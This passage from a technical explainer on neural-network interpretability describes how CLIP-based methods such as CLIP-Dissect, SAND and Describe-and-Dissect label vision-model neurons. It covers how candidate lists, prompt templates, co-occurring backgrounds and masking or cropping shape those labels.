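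Neither list suits a network that reads chest X-rays, so Srinivas and colleagues started from the class labels of existing X-ray datasets and asked GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, for short radiological descriptors of 14 disease classes. For atelectasis, a partial or complete collapse of the lung, it produced phrases such as "volume loss" and "linear or platelike opacities". They also added "No findings" for normal images. Because the list covers what radiologists look for, a neuron that responds to something else, such as lettering on the film, would probably still get a clinical label.

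*Mask-Free Neuron Concept Annotation for Interpreting Neural Networks in Medical Domain* (Kim, Ahn and Kim, 2024) takes its candidates from radiologists' reports, using a software library to extract the nouns. The paper argues that general-purpose lists do poorly on X-rays partly because they lack clinical terms. In the published peer reviews, one reviewer objected that many medical terms have more than one word, and another that nobody had validated the list. Kim and colleagues answered that a neuron can have several labels, as 361 of the 1,024 neurons in their network's penultimate layer did. The first reviewer replied that several one-word labels are not equivalent to one multi-word term.

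Lists of longer clinical phrases tend to contain near-duplicates. In *Mammo-CLIP Dissect* (2025), which applies the approach to mammography models, the five best candidates for one neuron all contain the word "calcification". This overlap makes it more credible that the neuron responds to calcification in general, but the choice among the five may depend on tiny differences in score.

### Prompt templates

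CLIP learned from captions, so the wording around a candidate affects its score. CLIP-Dissect uses the bare word. Srinivas and colleagues put each candidate into 20 templates, among them "a photo of a {}.", "a blurry photo of a {}." and "There is a small {} in the scene", and combine the results. The standard way to do this, which Radford and colleagues used with CLIP itself, is to average the text embeddings. If $p_1, \dots, p_n$ are the templates and each embedding has length 1, the candidate's vector is

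$$\bar{T}(t) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} T(p_j(t))$$

The inner product of an image's embedding with the averaged text embedding $\bar{T}(t)$ equals the average of the image's $n$ CLIP scores. If "carton" scores 0.26, 0.28 and 0.30 in three templates, the combined score is 0.28. Users normally then rescale $\bar{T}(t)$ to length 1, which raises the score a little. Averaging makes the ranking depend less on any one wording. Each list then has 20 times as many texts to embed, but it only needs to be embedded once.

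Most templates assume the candidate is a noun, so a list that includes verbs and adjectives produces prompts such as "a photo of a striped", which few captions would contain. For X-rays, Srinivas and colleagues use the single template "a chest x-ray containing {}", which puts an ambiguous phrase like "volume loss" in its medical context.

### When the right word is missing

Oikarinen and Weng measured how much the list matters by labelling the final-layer neurons of the ImageNet ResNet-50 with five different lists. They used ImageNet's validation set as the probing set for all five, and again scored each label by how close its meaning was to the class name.

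| Candidate list | Average closeness in meaning |
|---|---|
| Broden concept names | 0.420 |
| 3,000 common words | 0.416 |
| 10,000 common words | 0.470 |
| 20,000 common words | 0.526 |
| The 1,000 ImageNet class names | 0.975 |

The jump in the last row suggests that most of the error in the other rows comes from words missing from the candidate list. The neurons, the images and CLIP are the same, and the method nearly always finds the right class name when it is available. Some of the error is unavoidable with single-word candidates, since none can fully match a class name like "great white heron".

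The last row, however, both adds the correct names and removes thousands of other words that might have scored higher. Running the method on the 20,000 words and the class names together would separate the two effects.

A list's length also matters less than its relevance. Broden's list of about 1,200 names does as well as 3,000 common words. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) includes a similar comparison for WWW, another CLIP-based labelling method, on a ResNet-18 trained on Places365 scenes. Broden's list scored 0.459 for closeness in meaning, and 3,000 common words scored 0.429. Most of the Places365 class names are in Broden, so the shorter list contained many of the right answers.

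Hidden neurons have no class names, so nobody can look up whether the right description is on the list. In *Contrastive Semantic Projection*, Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (2026) tested the value of extra candidates in another way. They started with the class names of ImageNet-21k, a much larger version of ImageNet. For each neuron, they then showed its top-activating images to a vision-language model (a language model that accepts images as input) and added the labels it produced. To score a winning label, they generated images from it and divided the neuron's average activation on those images by its highest activation on the probing set.

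Averaged over two ResNets, two sparse autoencoders and several scoring rules, the extra candidates raised this figure by 8% in relative terms. Writing the candidates from active and inactive images together raised the gain to 10%. With CLIP-Dissect, the figure rose from 31% to 36% on ResNet-50, but only from 33% to 34% on one of the autoencoders. Depending on the network and the scoring rule, between 34 and 83 of the 200 neurons received one of the new labels, so most kept a name from the original list. Images produced from even the improved labels activated the neurons well below their maximum.

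Extra candidates don't always help. For a skin-lesion model, Bouanani and colleagues expanded the original list of eight diagnoses with labels written by GPT-5.2. They chose GPT-5.2 because the vision-language models they had used before tended to give generic, non-medical labels. They then measured the correlation between a neuron's activations and a dermatology model's scores for its label. For two of the five scoring rules, the correlation fell when the list grew. The drops could be noise, since there were only 64 neurons, but a longer list does give a poor scoring rule more wrong labels to choose from.

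### Describe-and-Dissect

The alternative to a prepared list is to write new candidate descriptions for each neuron. *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (Bai, Iyer and colleagues, 2025) does this with Describe-and-Dissect, a pipeline of existing models.

The method of Bai and colleagues first adds crops to the probing set. These are rectangles cut from the most active regions of the top-activating images. The method then selects the neuron's top images from the photographs and crops together. Bai and colleagues show examples in which the candidate descriptions include irrelevant details when the crops are left out.

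BLIP, an image-captioning model, writes a caption for each of these images. GPT-3.5 Turbo cuts unnecessary detail from the captions, then writes labels of one to five words that cover what most of them have in common. It usually writes five candidates per neuron. The prompt includes two worked examples, whose answers are "multicolored textiles" and "red-themed scenes".

To choose among the five, the pipeline generates ten images from each with Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, and runs all 50 through the network under study. It ranks the images by how strongly they activate the neuron. For each candidate it takes the five best-ranked images, squares their ranks and averages them, and the candidate with the lowest average comes first. If candidate $j$ finishes in place $r_j$, its score is

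$$\text{score}_j = (5 - r_j) \times \bar{s}_j$$

where $\bar{s}_j$ is the average similarity, in CLIP's image embeddings, between the candidate's generated images and the neuron's top-activating images.

The similarity factor can favour a confounder even when its images activate the neuron less. Suppose the best five images for "cardboard boxes" rank 1, 2, 4, 5 and 7, and those for "cats in boxes" rank 3, 6, 8, 9 and 10. The averages of the squared ranks are 19 and 58, so "cardboard boxes" comes first, with a factor of 4, and "cats in boxes" second, with a factor of 3. If the similarities are 0.60 and 0.75, the scores are 2.40 and 2.25, and the correct label, "cardboard boxes", wins. But the real top images are full of cats, which raises the similarity for "cats in boxes". If it rose above 0.80, the wrong label would win.

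The exact formula seems to matter little. Bai and colleagues tried three versions, two of which leave out the similarity factor, and human ratings averaged 3.91, 3.93 and 3.95 out of 5. The selection step as a whole also has a modest effect. In a separate comparison, the first candidate averaged 3.84 and the selected one 3.97, with no gain in the earliest of the four layers.

In the main evaluation, crowdworkers saw a neuron's ten top-activating images with the labels from four methods. They rated from 1 to 5 how well each label described most of the images, then picked the best label. The study covered 200 neurons from each of four layers of ResNet-50 and 50 from each of four layers of a ResNet-18 trained on scenes, with three raters per neuron.

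| Method | ResNet-50: rating | ResNet-50: chosen as best | ResNet-18: rating | ResNet-18: chosen as best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describe-and-Dissect | 4.15 | 50.9% | 4.14 | 54.7% |
| CLIP-Dissect | 3.67 | 23.1% | 3.52 | 19.4% |
| MILAN | 3.21 | 13.3% | 3.14 | 13.3% |
| Network Dissection | 3.14 | 12.7% | 3.33 | 12.6% |

Describe-and-Dissect's lead is large and holds for both networks, but the set-up may have favoured it. Raters saw the images that Describe-and-Dissect had selected as most strongly activating each neuron. A different selection method, such as ranking by maximum activation, would probably have suited MILAN better. Bai and colleagues also discarded about a quarter of the responses because the rater chose as best a label that they hadn't rated among the highest. They advise taking such comparisons "with a grain of salt".

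The results differ for final-layer neurons, where Describe-and-Dissect scored 0.459 for closeness in meaning to the class names and MILAN scored 0.279. Bai and colleagues left CLIP-Dissect out of this test because they considered it unfair that its list might contain the class name or something near it. CLIP-Dissect's published score for the same network and probing images, with a list of 20,000 common words, is 0.523.

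They tried a version of their pipeline in which CLIP captions each image with one of those 20,000 words. It scored 0.447, so BLIP's free captions added little on these neurons. CLIP-Dissect scored higher with the same words, so the language model may lose some accuracy when it summarises the captions. In the hidden layers, they found single words much more limiting, but they support this with examples rather than ratings.

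The pipeline took about 39 seconds per neuron on one GPU. At that rate, it would need about 42 hours to label the nearly 4,000 ResNet-50 neurons that CLIP-Dissect labelled in under four minutes. Once the pipeline has the images, it works only from captions, so Bai and colleagues expect it to miss purely visual properties such as contrast.

Written candidates have their own biases. Many of the published labels, such as "blue-themed scenes", "green-themed imagery" and "yellow-themed flora and patterns", follow the pattern of the example in the prompt. The pipeline also writes a label even when there may be nothing to describe. In a network that classifies satellite images, it labelled 42% of one layer's neurons "fishing". Removing all of these neurons did not change the accuracy for any class, as one would expect if they were almost never active.

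### Labels at the wrong level

A label can refer to the right part of an image and still be too general or too specific. Without the summarising step, one neuron that responds to the colour orange was labelled "pile of oranges", a caption that fitted only one of its images. Summarising corrects this but can make labels too general. Describe-and-Dissect labelled a neuron with no clear theme "patterned items", and it gave a neuron that probably detects animal ears a broader label that left out the ears and wrongly added "resting".

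Comparing labels with human descriptions is a poor way to catch vagueness. Bai and colleagues compared several methods with the human descriptions collected for MILAN, on 103 neurons whose annotators had agreed relatively well. Labelling every neuron "depictions" scored higher than every method on all three measures of text similarity. Even for these neurons, the descriptions differed so much that a word with almost no content was closer to them on average than a specific label. Rating labels against top-activating images has some of the same weakness, since "green-themed imagery" is true of any set of green pictures.

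The candidate list limits how precise a label can be. One of the ResNet-101 neurons that Bouanani and colleagues examined is active on natural scenery with several trees. Images generated from "cedar of Lebanon", which was too specific, reached only 7% of the neuron's highest activation, and those from "outdoor scene", which was too general, reached 13%. Images from "natural forest setting" reached 25%, but that label became available only after the vision-language model had seen inactive images as well as active ones. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) presents a framework that supports explanations at several levels of detail, which avoids committing to one level in advance.

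Early layers have a more specific problem, because their neurons respond to colours and edges while captions mostly name objects and scenes. Oikarinen and Weng list four neurons in the first block of ResNet-50 that CLIP-Dissect labelled "snorkeling", while MILAN's descriptions of them were mostly about blue or green objects. All four were among the neurons scored as most interpretable, so a high score doesn't rule out this error. In ResNet-152, CLIP-Dissect labelled a first-layer neuron "underwater" when it probably detects blue, and the human annotators made the same mistake.

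Researchers sometimes disagree about which level is right. Bai and colleagues describe an early neuron for which crops suggested only "blue" while whole photographs suggested "aquatic", and count "aquatic" as the better label. Oikarinen and Weng treat the very similar label "underwater" as an error. Oikarinen and Weng's view fits the network's structure better, because each value in an activation map at the end of ResNet-50's first block depends on a patch about 35 pixels wide, which is enough to detect blue but rarely enough to tell the sea from a blue wall.

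## How co-occurring background produces wrong labels

A neuron can get the wrong label even when the right word is on the candidate list and CLIP describes the images accurately. The images that activate the neuron may share a background, and CLIP may match them more strongly to the name of that background than to the name of the feature the neuron detects.

### A linear model of the error

Suppose CLIP's embedding space has one direction for cartons, the unit vector $\mathbf{c}$, and another at right angles to it for cats, the unit vector $\mathbf{f}$. A photograph of a cat in a carton activates the carton neuron, and its embedding is

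$$\mathbf{v} = 0.6\,\mathbf{c} + 0.8\,\mathbf{f}$$

This vector has length 1, because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. If the text "carton" has the embedding $\mathbf{c}$ and "cat" has the embedding $\mathbf{f}$, "carton" scores 0.6 and "cat" scores 0.8, so the neuron gets the label "cat". (Real CLIP scores for matching pairs are nearer 0.3, but only their order affects the label.) The neuron's activation affects the label only by selecting the photograph.

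Adding more photographs doesn't help if they also contain cats. Bouanani and colleagues write the embedding of the $k$-th active image as $\alpha_k \mathbf{c} + \beta_k \mathbf{f} + \boldsymbol{\epsilon}_k$, where $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}_k$ stands for everything else in the image. The average over $K$ images is

$$\bar{\mathbf{v}} = \bar{\alpha}\,\mathbf{c} + \bar{\beta}\,\mathbf{f} + \bar{\boldsymbol{\epsilon}}$$

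The last term shrinks as $K$ grows, provided that the other content varies from image to image, but the cat term doesn't. If $\beta_k$ is 0.8 in every image, its average is 0.8 however large $K$ is. WPMI without its prior gives the same ranking as this average.

The label depends on the share $p$ of active photographs that contain a cat. Suppose each of the other photographs shows a carton with a different object, also with weight 0.8. Against the average, "carton" still scores 0.6 and "cat" scores $0.8p$, so "cat" scores higher whenever $p$ is above 0.75.

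A larger sample protects against chance coincidences. If half of all cartons contain cats and the top images are four cartons drawn at random, all four contain cats one time in 16. With 28 images, the chance that more than three quarters contain cats is about 0.2%. But if nine in ten cartons contain cats, a larger sample makes the wrong label more certain.

A more detailed candidate only partly solves the problem. If the text "cat in a carton" has an embedding halfway between $\mathbf{c}$ and $\mathbf{f}$, it scores $(0.6 + 0.8)/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.99$, which is higher than either single word. That label mentions the carton, but it wrongly implies that the neuron activates only when a cat is present.

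Real embeddings approximately follow the linear model. In *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, Zaazou and Thomas (2026) pasted objects onto unrelated backgrounds to make 300,000 composite images. They compared each composite's embedding with the sum of the embeddings of the object alone and the background alone. The average cosine similarity was 0.82 for a CLIP model and 0.91 for SigLIP 2, a newer model of the same kind. Comparable networks trained without text scored between 0.66 and 0.75. CLIP's score may be partly due to its embeddings of natural images all pointing in broadly similar directions, a property Zaazou and Thomas mention.

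Bouanani and colleagues also varied the number of top-activating images from 10 to 100. One of the methods they tested, SemanticLens, averages the images' CLIP embeddings and picks the closest text, as the linear model does. On ResNet-50, images generated from its labels reached 29% of a neuron's highest activation when the method used 10 photographs, and 24% when it used 100. For CLIP-Dissect, the figure fell from 32% to 30%. These results show that using more images can make labels worse. Bouanani and colleagues attribute this to the weakly activating images further down the ranking, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of recurring objects.

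### Confounders outside the active region

In the linear model, the cat has no effect on the neuron, but the model does not specify where the cat is. If the cat lies on the floor beside the carton, the activation map is high over the carton and low over the cat. A stronger check than the map is to cover the cat and run the photograph through the network again. If the activation barely changes, and covering the carton instead removes it, the cat is a confounder. This check is especially useful for vision transformers, where the most active patch can be far from the content that caused the activation. Masking and cropping are meant to prevent wrong labels from such confounders by hiding everything outside the active region from CLIP.

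Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2026), in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, give an example from the related task of explaining a classifier's prediction in words. An existing method, Text-To-Concept, converts the classifier's features for a whole image into CLIP's embedding space and finds the nearest texts. For a photograph that the classifier recognised as a cat, the method produced the explanation "cushions".

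Yamauchi and colleagues' method finds the units that contributed most to the prediction, synthesises an image that activates them strongly, and compares that image with the texts. It returned "whisker spots", which is a more plausible reason for predicting a cat than "cushions". However, the candidate list made such an answer likely, because 100 of the 130 candidates in their standard set-up are general descriptions of the predicted class. The example concerns a prediction that draws on many neurons, but "cushions" is the same kind of mistake as labelling the carton neuron "cat", because it describes something prominent in the photograph that the network didn't rely on.

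### Confounders inside the active region

A cat sitting in a carton is hard to separate from it in an activation map. In a 7 by 7 map of a photograph 224 pixels wide, each cell corresponds to a 32 by 32 pixel square, which can easily contain both fur and cardboard. The map then can't show which of them the neuron responds to. The best evidence is a photograph that contains only one of them, such as an empty carton that activates the neuron strongly or a cat on a sofa that doesn't activate it.

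Bouanani and colleagues found a sparse autoencoder feature that existing methods labelled "spider" or "garden spider". Almost all of its top-activating images show spiders, but the fifth-highest shows a web with no spider. Images generated from the text "spider web" also activated the feature strongly, while images generated from the spider labels did not. A spider usually sits on its web, so a mask around the active region would often have kept both the spider and the web.

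SemanticLens labelled one ResNet-50 neuron "resort area", though "thatch palm" was more accurate. Another method labelled it "palm", which is correct but more general. Cropping the images to the trees would remove the pools and buildings, but the label might still include "resort", since palms alone suggest one.

Some confounders fill the entire image, so masking can't remove them. In a skin-lesion model, several methods labelled one feature "trichoscopic close-up", the name of a technique for taking magnified pictures of hair and scalp. Bouanani and colleagues' method compares images that activate a feature with similar images that activate it only weakly. The same technique had produced both sets of images, so it couldn't explain the difference in activation, and their method chose "longitudinal nail streaks" instead.

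They selected these neurons as illustrations, so the examples show that the error occurs but not how often.

### When the background label is right

Sometimes the neuron does respond to the cat and "cat" is the correct label, but the top-activating images may look exactly the same as before. The table gives invented activations for four neurons that would be indistinguishable if every top image showed a cat in a carton.

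| What the neuron responds to | Cat in a carton | Carton only | Cat only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartons | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Cats | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Either one | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| The combination | 10 | 1 | 1 |

Only the last two columns distinguish the four neurons. To fill them in, a researcher can look for photographs that show one object alone, or edit photographs to add and remove objects.

Shah, Park and colleagues (2022), in *MODELDIFF*, used the adding test on whole classifiers. They trained ResNet-18 networks on a set of ImageNet animal photographs, some with the usual random crops and flips and some without. Adding a spider web to random images raised the average confidence in "spider" by 15% in the networks trained with crops and flips, but by only 1% in the others.

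Both kinds of network had learned from the same photographs of spiders on webs, but only the first kind used the web as a cue. For the second, the web was a confounder. Co-occurrence in the training data therefore doesn't determine whether a network uses the background.

The same test works for a single neuron, but a pasted object also adds sharp edges and covers part of the picture, so the researcher should paste in an unrelated object of the same size as a comparison. If only the cat raises the activation, the neuron responds to cats.

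### When CLIP misreads the image

In all the examples so far, the chosen word described something in the photographs. CLIP can also give its highest score to a word that describes nothing in them. If "suitcase" outscores "carton" on plain photographs of cartons, the error comes from CLIP. Testing CLIP separately on images whose content is known can reveal such errors.

Many of these misreadings are close to correct. In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) classed 46.6% of a CLIP model's ImageNet errors as confusions between similar-looking categories, such as identifying a chimpanzee as a siamang. A reader could still learn roughly what a neuron responds to from a label that is wrong in this way.

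CLIP's general tendencies cause other errors and also affect the ordinary confounders described above. They help determine whether the weights in the linear model are 0.6 and 0.8 or 0.8 and 0.6.

CLIP gives more weight to large objects. Abbasi, Nazari and colleagues (2025), in *CLIP Under the Microscope*, took COCO photographs containing several objects and checked which object's name scored highest. With OpenAI's CLIP, the largest object scored highest 51% of the time, and the three smaller objects did so 25%, 14% and 10% of the time. They argue that a large object receives more of the image encoder's attention because it covers more of the patches that the encoder combines into one vector.

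The text encoder is similarly biased towards whatever a text mentions first. When Abbasi and colleagues compared texts naming four objects with texts naming one, OpenAI's CLIP matched the longer text to its first object about half the time. The embedding of "cat in a carton" may therefore lie closer to "cat" than to "carton", whereas the linear model assumed it was halfway between them.

An object's position in the image affects CLIP's accuracy, as does its size. Chew, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?*, showed CLIP photographs of an object on, beside or under a piece of furniture, with four descriptions to choose from. The correct description named both the object and the furniture. A small OpenAI model chose correctly 62.9% of the time when the object was on the furniture, near the centre of the picture, and 31.9% of the time when it was beside or under the furniture.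 A larger model scored 94.2% and 76.7%, so the choice of CLIP model matters considerably. Accuracy also dropped in artificial images that kept the object's size constant.

Chew and colleagues found that the vectors for individual patches still contained information about off-centre objects, but the encoder lost it when it combined the vectors. *Adapting Vision-Language Models from Iconic to Inclusive for Multi-Label Recognition Without Labels* (2026) similarly concludes that CLIP encodes the most conspicuous object together with its surroundings and neglects other objects. According to *Is CLIP ideal?* (2025), the embedding of an image with more than six to eight objects is about as close to the objects' names as the embedding of random noise is.

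When a cat sits in a carton, several of these tendencies favor the cat. It is often in the middle of the picture, and it may hide much of the carton.

### Printed words and habitual settings

Cartons often have words printed on them, and CLIP is strongly affected by words in images. Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025), in *SCAM*, photographed objects next to sticky notes with an unrelated handwritten word, such as a clock beside the word "taxi". They also made a copy of each photograph with the writing covered in the colour of the note. CLIP and similar models had to choose between the object's name and the written word. Across 99 models, the writing lowered accuracy by an average of 26 percentage points. One of OpenAI's larger models fell from 99% to 40%.

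These models had only two options, so the results don't show how often a written word would beat 20,000 other candidates. But a long list of common words will usually include the word on the box. If a box is marked "bananas", the neuron might get the label "banana" even though no fruit is visible. Masking wouldn't remove the words, because they lie inside the active region. Painting over them and repeating the CLIP scoring would show whether they caused the label.

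The tendency probably comes from the captions used in training. In *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, Lin, He and colleagues (2023) examined LAION-2B, a public collection of about two billion captioned images. They found text in more than half of the images, and the captions often repeated it. When they removed all the text from those images, the average CLIP score between image and caption fell from 0.336 to 0.297. Retouching areas of similar shape elsewhere lowered it only to 0.326. The builders of LAION-2B had used OpenAI's CLIP to select the images, which may have increased the share with text.

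CLIP also associates objects with the places where they usually appear. *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (Wang et al., 2024) introduced CounterAnimal, a benchmark of animal photographs divided by background into an easy set and a hard set. CLIP is less accurate on the hard set, and Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to unfamiliar backgrounds.

Agarwal and colleagues dispute that interpretation. They divided each image into groups of similar patches, blocked CLIP's attention to one group at a time, and measured how far the score fell. This showed whether a prediction depended mainly on the object or on the background. By this measure, the background caused only 6.7% of the errors on CounterAnimal and 9.1% on ImageNet. Differences in pose and confusion between similar species explained many of the other errors.

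Those figures may understate how often CLIP relies on backgrounds, because a familiar background often leads to the right answer. In one photograph, CLIP correctly identified a water ouzel (a bird that lives by streams) from the surrounding water. When Agarwal and colleagues used an image-editing model to move objects from 33 ImageNet classes into 20 other settings, accuracy fell by an average of 23.8 percentage points. It hardly changed for some classes but fell by more than 50 points for others. Imperfect editing may explain part of the drop.

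Zaazou and Thomas report a similar weakness on Waterbirds, a benchmark that shows water birds and land birds against both water and land backgrounds. CLIP identified the kind of bird correctly 74.5% of the time overall, but only 51.3% of the time for the worst combination of bird and background, which is close to guessing.

A neuron could get the wrong label if CLIP favours "parcel" for a picture of a doorstep with no parcel on it. Removing the object from an image and scoring the background alone would show whether CLIP does this. *Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration for Debiased Zero-Shot Recognition* (2025) reports that class names keep a non-zero score on images that contain only background. That alone is weak evidence, since almost any image and text have a CLIP score above zero. It would be better to compare the score for "parcel" on empty doorsteps with its score on empty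 beaches.

Checking a label with a second model of the same type provides only limited evidence that the label is right. Like CLIP, SigLIP and its successor are biased towards large objects, do worse away from the centre of the image and perform poorly on Waterbirds, so they may well repeat CLIP's mistake.

### How the probing set creates co-occurrence

In the linear model, the label depends on $p$, the share of active photographs that contain a cat. If the probing set comes from a pet website, $p$ might be 0.9, and "cat" scores 0.72 against 0.6 for "carton". If it comes from a warehouse, $p$ might be 0.05, and "cat" scores only 0.04, so the label changes to "carton" even though the network is the same.

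Photographers create much of this co-occurrence because they choose what is worth photographing, and an empty carton rarely is. They also tend to place the main object near the centre, where CLIP gives it more weight.

Selecting the top-activating images can then increase the overlap. Suppose only a fifth of the cartons in a probing set contain cats, but the neuron responds most strongly to open cartons. Cats can't sit in closed cartons, so most of the top images may contain cats. Counting cats across the whole probing set wouldn't reveal this.

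CLIP-Dissect's results on final-layer neurons confirm that labels depend on the probing set. SoftWPMI's accuracy was 48.8 percentage points lower with CIFAR-100 as the probing set than with ImageNet's validation set, so at least 48.8% of the neurons must have received a different label. Most of the drop probably comes from CIFAR-100 lacking good examples of many classes, not from confounders.

Zaazou and Thomas pasted the same object onto $K$ unrelated backgrounds, chosen at random, and averaged the CLIP embeddings. As $K$ grew, the average moved closer to the object's name and further from the names of the backgrounds, and the variance due to the choice of backgrounds fell in proportion to $1/K$. A general background component remained, the same for every object. The prior in WPMI can reduce such a component, but it does little about cats that appear only with the carton neuron.

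If cats and cartons appeared together in the network's training data, the neuron may have learned to respond to cats. A probing set drawn from that same data can't show whether it did. A second probing set in which cats and cartons mostly appear apart would help. If the label changes to "carton", the cats in the first set were probably confounders. If it stays "cat" and the new top images show cats without cartons, the neuron probably responds to cats.

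## Masking and cropping the image to the active region

Finding photographs in which cats and cartons appear separately takes work. If the cat lies outside the neuron's active region, it is quicker to hide the cat from CLIP, either by masking (blanking out every pixel outside the region) or by cropping (cutting out a rectangle around the region). Both methods recover some of the information that CLIP-Dissect discards when it averages the activation map.

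### From an activation map to a mask

SAND, the method of Srinivas and colleagues, takes the images that strongly activate a neuron, masks everything outside the active region, and uses CLIP to match what remains with a list of candidate descriptions.

A mask can start the same way as in Network Dissection, by enlarging the activation map and keeping the pixels above a threshold. Masking the photograph takes one more operation. If $S_k(x)$ is the enlarged map of neuron $k$ for image $x$, and $\tau$ is the threshold, then in general

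$$M_k(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{where } S_k(x) > \tau \\ 0 & \text{elsewhere} \end{cases} \qquad\qquad \tilde{x} = M_k(x) \odot x$$

The symbol $\odot$ denotes multiplying each pixel by its mask value, which turns the hidden pixels black. A method could also fill them with grey or another colour.

Enlarging the map makes it look more precise than it is. In a 7 by 7 map of a photograph 224 pixels wide, neighbouring values lie 32 pixels apart. If the carton neuron has the value 10 at one position and 0 at the next, linear interpolation falls steadily from 10 to 0 between them. The edge of the mask is then 16 pixels from the active position with a threshold of 5, and about 26 pixels away with a threshold of 2, regardless of where the cardboard ends.

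Network Dissection uses a single threshold per neuron, which leaves some images with no active region. A threshold set to a fraction of each image's peak activation always keeps part of the image visible, even when the peak is low. The choice matters less for top-activating images, since they all have high peaks.

In SAND, the setting η controls the mask. Srinivas and colleagues use η = 0.10, and checked how much the labels depend on it by relabelling 50 neurons from each of two ResNet-50 layers with other values of η. (Oikarinen and Weng use the same letter for Network Dissection's IoU cut-off of 0.04.)

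| η | Layer 1: same label | Layer 4: same label | Layer 1: average similarity | Layer 4: average similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 76% | 86% | 0.967 | 0.980 |
| 0.15 | 78% | 86% | 0.971 | 0.974 |
| 0.20 | 78% | 88% | 0.969 | 0.979 |

The last two columns give the cosine similarity between the old and new labels in a text-embedding space. The labels change more in layer 1, which Srinivas and colleagues attribute to its neurons responding to finer spatial detail.

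The average similarities look almost perfect partly because unchanged labels count as 1. The labels that did change have an average similarity of about 0.81 to 0.87. How close a match that is depends on the text encoder. When Bai and colleagues compared MILAN's labels for final-layer neurons with the class names, CLIP's text encoder gave an average similarity of 0.71 and a sentence-embedding model gave 0.28 for the same labels. So 0.81 is not an especially close match on CLIP's scale.

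Still, most labels stay the same when η changes fourfold, so SAND doesn't need a finely tuned threshold. This test doesn't show whether masking is better than giving CLIP the whole photograph, because every setting uses a mask.

### Does masking improve the labels?

Srinivas and colleagues had workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdwork site, evaluate SAND's labels. They also built an automatic test, because human ratings are slow and expensive to collect. It uses Stable Diffusion to make images from a label and runs them through the network. The score is the share of generated images whose activations rank in the neuron's top 0.1%.

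The label goes into ten templates, such as "{} in sunlight" and "There is a {} in the image." Srinivas and colleagues looked at images generated from a much larger set of templates and kept those that gave the best quality or the most variety. The table shows the results for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet.

| Layer | Network Dissection | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | SAND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.177 | 0.143 | 0.154 | 0.239 |
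| 2 | 0.110 | 0.080 | 0.143 | 0.158 |
| 3 | 0.091 | 0.077 | 0.102 | 0.149 |
| 4 | 0.119 | 0.082 | 0.228 | 0.381 |
| All | 0.124 | 0.096 | 0.157 | 0.232 |

Only one ordinary image in a thousand reaches the top 0.1%, so all four methods do far better than chance. SAND scores highest in every layer, but its lead over CLIP-Dissect is clear only in layer 4, where the gap is 0.153, with standard errors of 0.043 for SAND and 0.033 for CLIP-Dissect. In layer 2 the gap is 0.015, smaller than either method's standard error. SAND's lead was also narrower in the main version of the test, where an image only had to reach the top 1%.

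It is unclear how much of this lead comes from masking, because SAND also uses its own candidate list and prompt templates, and either could improve the labels without a mask. Bouanani and colleagues got better results from CLIP-Dissect on ResNet-50 just by adding candidates.

A further reason for caution is that the other two methods in the table, Network Dissection and Hernandez and colleagues' MILAN, both use the neuron's active region but score lower overall than CLIP-Dissect, which ignores it. Network Dissection does beat CLIP-Dissect in layer 1. Knowing where the neuron is active evidently doesn't make up for a limited vocabulary or a weak captioner. Isolating the effect of masking would require running SAND on whole photographs with the same list, templates and scoring rule.

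Masking also leaves some confounders in place. Srinivas and colleagues point to a layer 1 neuron whose label describes something in the top-activating images that doesn't cause the activation. They noticed the error when they generated images from the label.

### SAND on chest X-rays

The medical version of SAND uses a list of clinical phrases to label neurons in a ResNet-50 trained on chest X-rays. Srinivas and colleagues wanted to know whether the labels of hidden neurons made sense given how the network uses them. For several disease classes, they looked at the layer 4 neurons that most influenced the class, concentrating on high-scoring labels.

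| Disease class | Influential neurons in layer 4 | SAND's label |
|---|---|---|
| Pleural thickening | 519, 577 and 1126 | Irregular, nodular thickening |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 474 and 1320 | Enlarged heart silhouette |
| Pneumonia | 451 | Scarring or thickening |
| Atelectasis (collapsed lung) | 331 | Visualization of abdominal contents in chest |
| Atelectasis | 1396 | Enlarged cardiomediastinum |
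| Consolidation (lung tissue filled with liquid) | 257 | Abdominal contents in chest |

The first two classes fit their neurons well. The third fits only partly, perhaps because the neuron contributes to several classes. The labels in the last three rows have no obvious connection with the disease.

The matches are some evidence for the labels. Many of the phrases describe one of 14 disease classes, so if labels were spread evenly over the classes, a random label would match about one time in 14. Five matches would be very unlikely to happen by chance if these were the only neurons examined. But they are selected examples, and we can't tell how typical they are without the overall match rate.

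The mismatches are ambiguous too. "Abdominal contents in chest" describes a hernia, and it may be the wrong label for a neuron that detects something in the lung. The label may also be right, and the network may have learned to predict one condition from signs of another. The mask may add errors too, since a radiologist reads a shadow partly by its position in the chest, and hiding the rest of the X-ray can remove the landmarks that show that position.

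### Cropping the region instead

A crop is always rectangular, so it usually includes some background. Suppose the carton neuron is active at four positions along a diagonal of its map. The smallest rectangle around them contains 16 positions, 12 of them inactive. A mask would keep only the four active positions. Srinivas and colleagues list the ability to follow irregular shapes as one advantage of masking.

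In return, a crop looks more like an ordinary picture, with no blank areas for CLIP to misinterpret, and it fills CLIP's whole input. The version of CLIP that Bai and colleagues use, ViT-B/16, divides a 224 by 224 image into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. If the active region is a square 64 pixels wide, masking leaves it in 16 patches and blanks out the other 180. Cropping and enlarging the square spreads it over all 196. Because CLIP tends to favour large objects, the enlargement should help with the carton, though it also blurs the image.

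Describe-and-Dissect uses crops, and Bai and colleagues make them in three steps. The first is to set a threshold for the activation map with Otsu's method, a standard technique from 1979 for separating the foreground of an image from its background. A threshold divides the map into a foreground with share $W_f$ of the values and mean $\mu_f$, and a background with share $W_b$ and mean $\mu_b$. Otsu's method picks the threshold that maximises

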